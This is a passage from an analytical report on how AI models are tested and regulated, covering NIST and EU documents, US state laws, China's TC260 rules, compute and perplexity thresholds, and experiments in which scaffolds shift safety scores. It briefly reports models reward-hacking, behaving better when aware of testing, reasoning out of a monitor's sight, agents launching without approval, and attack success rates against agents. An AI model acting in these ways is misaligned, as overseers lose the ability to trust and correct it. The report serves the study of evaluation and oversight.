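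NIST has since started work on broader tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft, AI 200-2, that applies to "AI systems" and explicitly includes agentic ones. Its four-stage method lets an organisation build an assessment around its own goals, so it could choose to test its whole configuration. But two organisations can follow the same framework and test different things. Comments on the draft closed on October 6, 2026.

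A separate NIST programme tests models on data they have not seen before. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will begin with large vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The programme therefore does not assume that a system takes only text, but it still assumes that the thing to be tested is a model. In November, NIST also asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for super intelligence. In an uplift study, evaluators compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system, so the result depends on the person as well as the system.

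### The institutes' guide

The International Network's guide excludes agentic evaluations, but the Network notes that many of the practices apply to them anyway. The documents it recommends for designing scaffolds and sandboxes (isolated environments where an agent can act without affecting anything outside) include NIST's AI 800-2, the draft with "language models" in its title.

The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations, and NIST (2026) described the preliminary consensus from that meeting as reflecting many of its own efforts, including the draft. The agreement between the two documents on what a test should cover is therefore weaker evidence than if two groups had reached it separately.

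The network probably excluded agents more because the science is unsettled than because its members thought agents unimportant. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members discussed open questions in evaluating agents when they met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time the network completed the guide. It was sensible to start by publishing advice on the part they understood better.

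Even within its scope, the guide is useful to a company with a complicated product. The International Network asks evaluators to make tests resemble practical use where they can. In its example of a customer-facing application, this means realistic prompts, interaction style and task difficulty. Evaluators should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, and justify the choice. The example doesn't include tools and memory, which may matter more for the airline than the style of the prompts.

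The guide also excludes the interpretation of results. On Kane's view of validity this is a large omission, because somebody can apply a score to the wrong system even when the evaluators followed every instruction in the guide. The guide asks evaluators to define in advance what they want to measure, which helps, but a customer who reads the score a year later may never see that definition.

### American state laws

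California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of very large models. The largest developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also explain how they manage such risks when they use their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Internal use often involves agents with tools, so a careful developer would test those too, but the law does not specify which scaffold to use.

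SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The developer must also describe how it decides what counts as substantial, which leaves the decision largely to the developer. It could count a powerful new tool as a modification or as a new product built on the same model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. If auditors check each developer against its own framework, the audits will cover scaffolds and tools only where that framework mentions them.

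### Services and applications

Some documents start from the product instead of the model, but this doesn't always lead to a broader test. Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119, an international series on testing AI, concerns "prompt-based text-to-text" systems that use generative AI. Such a system can include a router or a filter, but the test still consists of text in and text out, as it would for a bare model. An evaluator who stays within that scope could check whether the airline's assistant writes a correct answer about refunds, but would need another test to find out whether it paid the right amount.

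China's rules for generative AI services are structured similarly. TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, sets basic safety requirements, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since built on it. TC260-003 requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Evaluators draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from a separate set that it should refuse. Evaluators use another set to check that it doesn't refuse too often.

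These pass marks are unusually definite, so they depend on a score meaning the same thing in every architecture. A scaffold that splits questions among several workers could lower the refusal rate without any change in the model. Providers must repeat the safety assessment after important updates to the model, but no equally clear instruction covers changes to the scaffold alone.

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, names applications in its title as the thing to be tested. The International Network cites it for advice on matching a test to a business purpose. In hiring, for instance, a company that fears missing strong candidates needs a different measure from one that mostly wants to filter out weak ones. Singapore's January 2026 governance framework for agentic AI goes further, recommending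 that before deployment organisations test how accurately agents carry out whole tasks, follow policies and use tools. Of the documents outside the EU, this framework comes closest to covering what the airline needs to know.

### Declared and silent limits

The table compares five of these documents.

| Document | Object tested | Interface assumed | Trigger for retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Model, in versions that can differ in tools and safeguards | Tools and scaffold matched to expected use | Material change in model, tools, computing or integrations; six-monthly updates for the most capable models |
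| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Language model, with the scaffold as a setting | Automatically scored benchmark tasks, some for agents | None |
| International Network guide | Language model | Prompts and automatically graded responses | None |
| California SB 53 | Very large model | Not specified | New or "substantially modified" model |
| China TC260-003 | Generative AI service | Questions and answers | Important update to the model |

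The texts state most of the limits in the second and third columns. The International Network's scope section shows that the guide is not a method of testing agents, and the phrase "text-to-text" makes the interface fairly clear. Such limits do little harm when readers see them, but they can mislead a customer or an insurer who later receives a certificate that mentions the standard but not its scope.

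Most of the gaps are in the last column. A test with no rule for retesting implicitly treats the configuration as fixed, or leaves the user to work out when it has changed. Even the EU chapter, which has the most detailed triggers of the five, is unclear about memory. If the airline's assistant keeps notes on thousands of customers, it may behave differently after six months even if nobody has added a tool or integration. "Equivalent scaffolding" could include a store of old notes, but Samwald and colleagues don't mention one, and because notes build up gradually, there is no obvious point at which the change becomes material.

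Routing is similarly uncertain. A developer that evaluates a large model and a small one separately may satisfy the requirements for each. Whether it must also test the router depends on how a regulator reads "system architecture", a phrase that appears in a recital and not in a commitment. The commitments allow a single Model Report for several models when one cannot sensibly be assessed without the others. A developer with a router could use that option but has no explicit duty to do so.

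### Rules and practice

A broad rule doesn't prove that anyone runs a broad test. The EU chapter relies heavily on terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", and two developers could read the requirement to match expected use very differently. One might rebuild a customer's whole system, while the other might add a search tool to a standard benchmark and describe the difference in its Model Report. The AI Office receives the reports and could compare them, but the public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

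Developers may test more than a law or standard requires. A developer subject to a law that mentions only models may still test entire products, for example because it fears lawsuits, and a company that follows NIST's draft can repeat its tests every week.

Some testing frameworks are not public. On August 3, 2026, the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not release the document, the metrics or a date for companies to start using it, as Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tests cover a bare model or the products that people use.

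## Training records: compute and perplexity as stand-ins for danger

Testing a model thoroughly is expensive, so a law that requires tests has to specify which models need them. The EU and California decide this largely by the amount of computing used to train the model, a figure in the developer's training records. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that developers also agree on limits based on perplexity, another figure in those records. Both figures describe how a developer made a single network and leave out whatever somebody later builds around it.

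### What the laws count

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 500 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and below California's of 10<sup>26</sup>.

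The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The preamble counts compute used for any work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data, and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). California's SB 53 counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones. Its total covers the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever earns the model a reward as it attempts tasks) or other material modification by the developer. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer that uses one model to write training text for another could have a larger total under the EU Act than under SB 53.

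Neither law counts the operations a model uses after release to answer questions. If an operator lets a model reason for a hundred times longer, or gives it a payment tool, its training compute stays the same. The laws also don't add up the training compute of the models in a system. Ten models trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations each could work together as one product, and each would be below California's threshold.

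A compute threshold is meant only to select models for testing, not to certify that the rest are safe. It is useful for this because a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what "dangerous" means. The main risk is that a dangerous model falls below the threshold and isn't tested. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below 10<sup>25</sup>, using criteria that include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. In California, a state agency reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

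### Frontier models below the threshold

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, says many of them took far fewer, according to 机器之心's Chinese account of the post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The account also reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research.

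Training methods keep getting more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and fall below 10<sup>25</sup> after about 15 months. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers, according to 机器之心. If the estimate is right, lowering a threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> would offset about 15 months of efficiency gains.

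SB 53 applies to a developer once it has started training even one model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But the developer must publish a report only when it releases a model above that threshold, so it could release a stronger model without a report if more efficient training kept that model below the threshold. The law would not apply at all to a developer that never crossed the threshold.

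### Perplexity and its logarithm

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Evaluators take text that the model didn't see in training, go through it token by token, and record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p<sub>i</sub>*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A log-perplexity of 0.90 is a perplexity of about 2.5, which means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower is better. For a model fresh from pretraining, researchers usually call the log-perplexity its pretraining loss.

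*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that perplexity tracks the main source of progress in AI. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because data it expects takes few bits to store. On this view, developers get most of a model's intelligence from training a compressor on huge amounts of text, and later methods mostly put that intelligence to use. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support the argument. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

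*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

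According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki also concedes four weaknesses in the measure. Laboratories' numbers are hard to compare, a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, the measure misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Larsen and colleagues, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, aren't much worried about the second and fourth, because those affect when to slow down and they think the time has already come.

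### The tokenizer problem

The comparison problem begins with the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters:

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 0.90 | 225 | 0.225 |
| Model B | 300 | 0.80 | 240 | 0.240 |

Model B scores better per token but predicts the passage as a whole worse. It makes more predictions, and many of them are easy, such as the end of a word it has already begun.

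This matters for a limit that OpenAI and Anthropic would share. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so a naive comparison would put its models much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for, and dividing by characters instead of tokens does remove the problem. OpenAI's own chart may lack this correction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passes on a concern that the chart doesn't account for the company's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

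The choice of text is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI measured its losses on code from its own codebase, where its strongest internal model of November 2026 has a loss of 0.732. Anthropic used different data. According to 机器之心, its first model, Claude 1 from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on that data. If the two losses were comparable, Claude 1 would be far past the window where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make a shared dataset fairly easily. The third party would also need access to each model as it was before later training, which companies that keep their weights private would have to grant.

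### Equal loss, unequal capability

Developers measure loss before RL, which teaches models to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants, so even a perfectly comparable loss would describe a model that hardly anyone uses. The table shows figures from Kaplan's post, as 机器之心 reports them. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that Ho and colleagues built by fitting a single number per model to the results of many benchmarks.

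| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through. The same pattern appears within one company, where three versions of Claude Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

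Compute thresholds have nearly the opposite weakness. SB 53 counts the operations spent on RL, but its count doesn't reflect the benefit of a better training method that saves operations. Loss does reflect that benefit if the method improves pretraining, but it leaves out the effect of RL. Neither number changes if an operator later runs the model with longer reasoning. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, doesn't lower a model's perplexity, as Pachocki also acknowledges in overfeed.news's summary.

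Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how quickly models improve when perplexity is held fixed, using 19 reasoning models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's perplexity on the same texts, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear equation that predicts the ECI score from perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. This was 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models as a group, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

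A cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress if the result carried over to the leading laboratories, but Ivanov isn't sure that it does. The models in the sample come from a period when developers could improve pretraining and RL together, and under a cap they would move money and researchers to RL. This would probably raise the 52%, although RL might also reach a limit that only better pretraining can raise. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

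### The steep part of the curve

OpenAI's chart covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast (with a range of about four to ten times). If the faster rate continued, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to the top of Pachocki's window in about two and a half months, compared with nearly a year and a half at the old rate.

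Capability scores didn't accelerate nearly as much. On the other hand, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A regulator who watched only the loss would have seen almost no change in those years, then sudden rapid change.

METR has since offered a hypothesis to explain the mismatch. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's note, models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so the trends in loss and capability scores need not change at the same time. This hypothesis is hard to reconcile with any single conversion from loss to danger, because the operator sets how many tokens a model may generate.

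The steep part also has more ordinary explanations. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed research and the larger training runs then arrived together. In that case the rapid change might not last. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. For example, newer models may train more on code, which is also what OpenAI tests them on. Ivanov found little difference between testing on code, web pages or a mixture, though this was for open-weight models.

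### What happens once the number is a limit

So far, developers have had no reason to make a model's loss look worse. A limit based on loss would give them one, and doing it seems easy. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice that, but there are subtler methods, and some would be legitimate research decisions. A developer might switch to predicting several tokens at once, or to filling in masked words. Kaplan's examples include changing the learning rate late in training, as 机器之心 reports. Customers don't choose products by their pretraining loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by making it worse, whereas making a product score badly on capability tests would mean damaging the product or lying about it.

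Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards smaller base models and heavier RL, which may be the riskier combination. Anthropic trains models in thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in the reward of just one can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of its four latest models, where lower scores mean less misbehaviour, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Kaplan grants that stronger pretraining has its own danger, because models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

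A limit would also let unused discoveries pile up. Larsen and colleagues warn that researchers could keep improving their algorithms while the limit was in force, and that capability could jump if a company then broke the rule or someone stole the algorithms. They note that nearly every proposal for slowing AI has some version of this problem.

### What an average leaves out

Perplexity is also calculated from the average loss over tokens, and for an agent a single token can matter a great deal. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token refund record and gives the token for the correct amount a probability of only 1%. The customer will almost certainly get the wrong refund, but that token adds 4.6 to the total loss and only 0.0046 to the average.

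*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for a common class of language models, using the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a model can copy some endlessly long string with complete certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its log-perplexity on them approaches zero as they get longer. In the experiments, the easy string was all zeros and the hard one was zeros followed by a single one.

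Lower perplexity can also pick out the less accurate model, because it rewards well-placed confidence as well as correct answers. For yes-or-no questions, if a model is right with frequency *a* and always puts probability *c* on its own answer, its log-perplexity is

−*a* log *c* − (1 − *a*) log(1 − *c*)

A model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident scores 0.50, while one that is right 85% of the time but 99% confident scores 0.70. Lower scores are better, so the model that makes more mistakes ranks higher.

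### Systems that have no perplexity to compare

Perplexity is a property of the model inside an agent, not of the agent as a whole. It is the same whether the model has a payment tool, a search engine or no tools, so evaluators can't use it to distinguish an airline's booking assistant from the bare model. If they tried to measure the whole agent by letting it search before predicting each token, it might find the test text online and predict it perfectly, which would show only that the text was online.

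Log-perplexity is hard to compute for a diffusion language model, which starts with a masked or scrambled passage and fills in many positions over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The formula uses the probability of each token given everything before it, which this kind of model usually doesn't produce. Researchers generally compute an upper bound on the loss instead. The true loss may be lower by an unknown amount, so it could already be below a permitted minimum while the reported loss is still above it. Kaplan lists text diffusion among the changes that could make a loss look worse without weakening the final model.

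A multi-agent system has several losses and no agreed way of combining them. An average would depend on how often the system calls each model, and the lowest loss would ignore the other models. If all the agents are copies of one model, every reasonable method gives that model's loss, however many copies there are. In Agrawal and colleagues' off-switch game, each of two advertising agents waits for approval when it runs alone, but together they launch without it. Their perplexity would be the same in both cases.

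### Perplexity as one of several measures

The measure is still useful. Loss can distinguish a good model from a better one even after benchmarks top out, and a developer can measure it before RL begins, while there is still time to prepare tests for the finished system. Mowshowitz suggests tracking loss within one company's models first and leaving comparisons between companies for later, which avoids most of the tokenizer trouble. Larsen and colleagues support even the simple version of the limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect egregious gaming to be noticed, and see the gap after pretraining as a reason to add other limits. That seems right if companies do add them, but it would be a mistake for the industry to rely on a perplexity cap alone.

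According to 机器之心, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test models before release. Someone would still have to choose a scaffold and a computing budget for the capability index, so its score would apply to a particular configuration. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how compute is divided among uses, and how well people oversee what agents do on the company's own systems. The oversight measure is the most useful of these for the problem of architecture, because it has to cover agents with the tools and permissions they really have.

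## Controlled experiments: the same model in different scaffolds

Training records describe a model before anyone adds a scaffold. To measure how a scaffold changes a safety score, researchers can compare one model's results on the same test items with and without it. Gringras did this in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, whose October 2026 version covers 60,112 scored responses.

### Six models, four benchmarks, four set-ups

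The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2, in the versions available in February 2026. The 2,617 test items came from four sources:

- BBQ, the stereotype test with the forgetful book-club organiser (800 items).
- TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions (817 items).
- A sycophancy test, in which a user describes their background and opinions and then asks a question on which the model could simply agree with them (500 items, with results for every model except Gemini 3 Pro).
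- XSTest and OR-Bench, which mix 125 requests that a model should refuse with 375 harmless ones that it might wrongly refuse (500 items).

In the direct set-up, the model answers in a single call. ReAct lets it alternate between reasoning and using tools for up to five rounds. In the critic set-up, the model drafts an answer, checks it in a second call for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and may then revise it once. Map-reduce splits the item into sub-questions for separate workers, and a reducer combines their answers.

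Gringras preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report the most striking one. The plan set an equivalence margin of two percentage points, which Gringras considered the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. A scaffold passes the equivalence test only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its effect lies between −2 and +2 points. A small, noisy study that found no significant difference would still fail this test because its confidence interval would be too wide.

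The original sycophancy items turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras registered a replacement set and kept the old items as a control with no safety content.

### Small averages, large differences

Measured safety, the share of responses scored as safe, was 75.9% in the direct set-up, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic each lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, and both passed the equivalence test. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), which is about one extra unsafe score for every 14 items compared with direct calls.

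The averages look different when split by benchmark. These are the changes from the direct set-up, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The critic passed on average because its gain on TruthfulQA offset much of its loss on BBQ. Without TruthfulQA, its average effect would be about −3 points, outside the margin. Only four of the twelve combinations in the table pass on their own in the equivalence test.

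The critic's loss on BBQ came from items whose passages contain the answer, such as one saying that the younger organiser forgets people's names. Accuracy on those items fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while accuracy on the ambiguous ones rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. This is probably because a model told to watch for bias answers "unknown" even when the passage settles the question.

Gringras tested this with chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. With mild instructions, BBQ scores moved by less than four points for every model. With aggressive instructions to look for bias, all six models scored lower, by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral), and they answered "unknown" to questions that had a clear answer 31.6% of the time instead of 9.4%. The wording of the instructions in a scaffold can therefore affect scores more than the number of calls.

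Map-reduce's gain on XSTest and OR-Bench should also be read with caution, because three-quarters of those requests are harmless and a model can raise its score by refusing less often. GPT-5.2 improved by refusing fewer of the harmless requests, 37.1% under map-reduce compared with 57.1% in the direct set-up. But Llama 4's refusals of the unsafe requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

The sycophancy result is the hardest to fit to a general rule. Map-reduce barely changed the average, but the share of items on which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell by 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's share rose by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. Map-reduce therefore narrowed the gap between the two models from 38 points in direct testing to 2.4.

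What each model writes in its sub-questions may be part of the explanation, because a worker that never learns the user's politics can't tailor its answer to them. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions on about half the items. It resisted agreeing with the user on 18.7% of those items, compared with 46.0% of the rest. Llama 4 mentioned them on about a quarter of the items. Gringras found this pattern after the fact and presents it as an association, since the items on which a model repeats such details may differ in other ways.

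### Where the answer options disappear

Map-reduce's losses on BBQ and TruthfulQA seem to come mainly from dropped answer choices, as in the book-club example. Both tests are multiple-choice, but the decomposition call, which writes the sub-questions, rarely passes on the lettered options it receives. The workers therefore answer open questions, and the reducer has to turn their answers into a letter.

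Gringras recorded the inputs to 723 of these calls. Option markers appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the decomposition call (the sample included items without options) and in 75 of 150 inputs to the reducer. They appeared in 0 of 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third.

To see how much this mattered, Gringras built a version that appends the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models attempted 100 BBQ items and 100 TruthfulQA items in each set-up:

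| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Together, the models lost 173 safe answers under map-reduce and regained 103 of them, about 60%, in a new version that restored the missing options. That percentage is only a rough estimate of the share of losses caused by the missing options, because the new version also changed the workers' instructions and was run separately from the original.

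Other comparisons support the explanation. When Gringras sent the full question to three workers and then to a fourth call that combined their answers, the models gave as many correct multiple-choice answers as in single calls, 772 out of 1,100. So extra calls do no harm by themselves. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the loss either, since asking models to reason at length in a single call changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. In a small test of LangChain, a commercial framework whose map-reduce workers also see the original question, DeepSeek lost 4 points on 50 BBQ items, compared with 28 on the same items in Gringras's version.

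Much of the 7.3-point drop is therefore a measurement artifact, because the workers in effect took an open-ended test. The drop does not mean that map-reduce makes models 7.3 points more dangerous, since customers rarely ask multiple-choice questions.

But customers do send other information that a scaffold can drop. If the airline's assistant splits a refund request into sub-questions and omits the line saying that the ticket is non-refundable, the worker will reason sensibly but arrive at the wrong payment. The benchmark's number doesn't apply to that case, though the same kind of failure might occur.

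### Multiple choice and open answers

After noticing the missing options, Gringras then tested the effect of the answer format. Five models answered 220 questions both with and without answer options. Measured safety was higher without options on all three safety benchmarks, by 4.8 points on BBQ (94.3% to 99.2%), 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy (33.7% to 53.3%). On MMLU, the general knowledge benchmark, scores were 9.2 points lower without options.

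A shift of roughly 5 to 20 points is much larger than the average effect of ReAct or the critic, and it can change which model looks safest. On the sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Opus 42.1% in multiple-choice form, but in open form Opus scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 60.0%.

It isn't clear how much of this reflects the models' behaviour. A program scored the multiple-choice answers by reading the letters, but another language model judged the open answers. A lenient judge would produce the same pattern as a safer model. A check of 30 open BBQ answers found no lenient marks, but a language model did that check too. The experiment measures the combined effect of changing the format and the scoring.

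Scoring errors can be larger than any of these effects. In a side test of commercial frameworks, a script searched for a single capital letter and so read the pronoun "I" as an answer whenever a response began with words like "I can determine". Two frameworks scored 48 points apart until Gringras fixed the script, which reduced the gap to 15. In another case, the software omitted BBQ's answer options, so no model chose "unknown", and the frameworks at first appeared to have made every model much more biased. Gringras found both errors by reading the raw inputs and outputs.

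### Half a percent of the variance

Gringras also broke down the variation in the 60,112 scores by source. The choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of it and the choice of scaffold 0.5%, about 33 times less. A developer might conclude that testing the model without scaffolds is enough.

The figure is small partly because each response is scored 0 or 1, so scores vary widely even within one scaffold. Suppose half of all responses come from a scaffold that is 80% safe and half from one that is 70% safe. The variance between the scaffolds is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The ten-point difference in safety therefore explains only 1.3% of the variance. Most of the rest is variation between individual responses.

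The share also depends on which scaffolds the study includes. Two of the three hardly moved the average, and adding more like them would shrink the share further. The share also leaves out effects that point in opposite directions for different models or benchmarks, which the analysis counts separately as interactions. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds. The benchmark's 15.1% mostly reflects differences in how hard or strict the tests are, which the airline can't change, though it can choose its scaffold.

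For similar reasons, Gringras advises against using a single combined safety score to decide on deployment. The score's generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879.

### How far the results reach

The benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, which are stand-ins for more serious dangers. Gringras did not test whether scaffolds change a model's willingness to deceive people or its ability to help with cyberattacks, and there is no strong reason to expect the same numbers for those.

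The scaffolds were simple too. ReAct had a calculator, a notepad and a function that searched only the prompt. Fewer than a quarter of its records contain a tool call, so for most items it amounted to a direct call with a request to reason first. ReAct's equivalence result is therefore weak evidence about an agent that can search the web or make payments. Each scaffold also had its own internal prompts, so Gringras's study can't separate the effects of a scaffold's structure from those of its wording.

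The study also has an unusual conflict of interest, because Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Small choices about prompts and answer formats could have favoured Opus. Excluding Opus from the analysis reduces the map-reduce effect from −7.3 points to −5.6, and the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant. Gringras has released the code and asks for a replication with software built by a different model.

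### Agents with rules to follow

Other experiments have used tasks closer to commercial products. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) ("harness" is another word for scaffold) tested how well four models followed a bank's conduct rules in five scaffolds. The scaffolds' averages were close, from 87.3% to 92.1% of cases handled correctly. But Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four models when a reviewer checked its work, at 93.6%, and the least compliant when it could reach the policy only through a search tool, at 82.1%. A model always receives a policy that is in its prompt, but it probably has to search well to find one through a search tool. With 156 cases per combination of model and scaffold, the evidence that scaffolds affect models differently is only suggestive (p = 0.07), and the scaffold made no detectable difference for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

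Tests with deliberate attacks show larger effects. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), the rate of successful attacks on the same model could vary more than fourfold depending on the scaffold. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in the Nanobot scaffold, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in two others. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that scaffolds for scientific work made some models more likely to comply with harmful requests, but had no effect on others or made them less likely to comply.

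A good scaffold may do little to make a bad model safer. *ActBench* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in six scaffolds and found it vulnerable on at least 73.7% of malicious runs in every scaffold. Changing only the model within a fixed scaffold changed the attack success rate by 84.3%. On this evidence, it would be wrong to replace the assumption that safety is a property of the model with the assumption that it is a property of the scaffold.

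### Capability tests with commercial scaffolds

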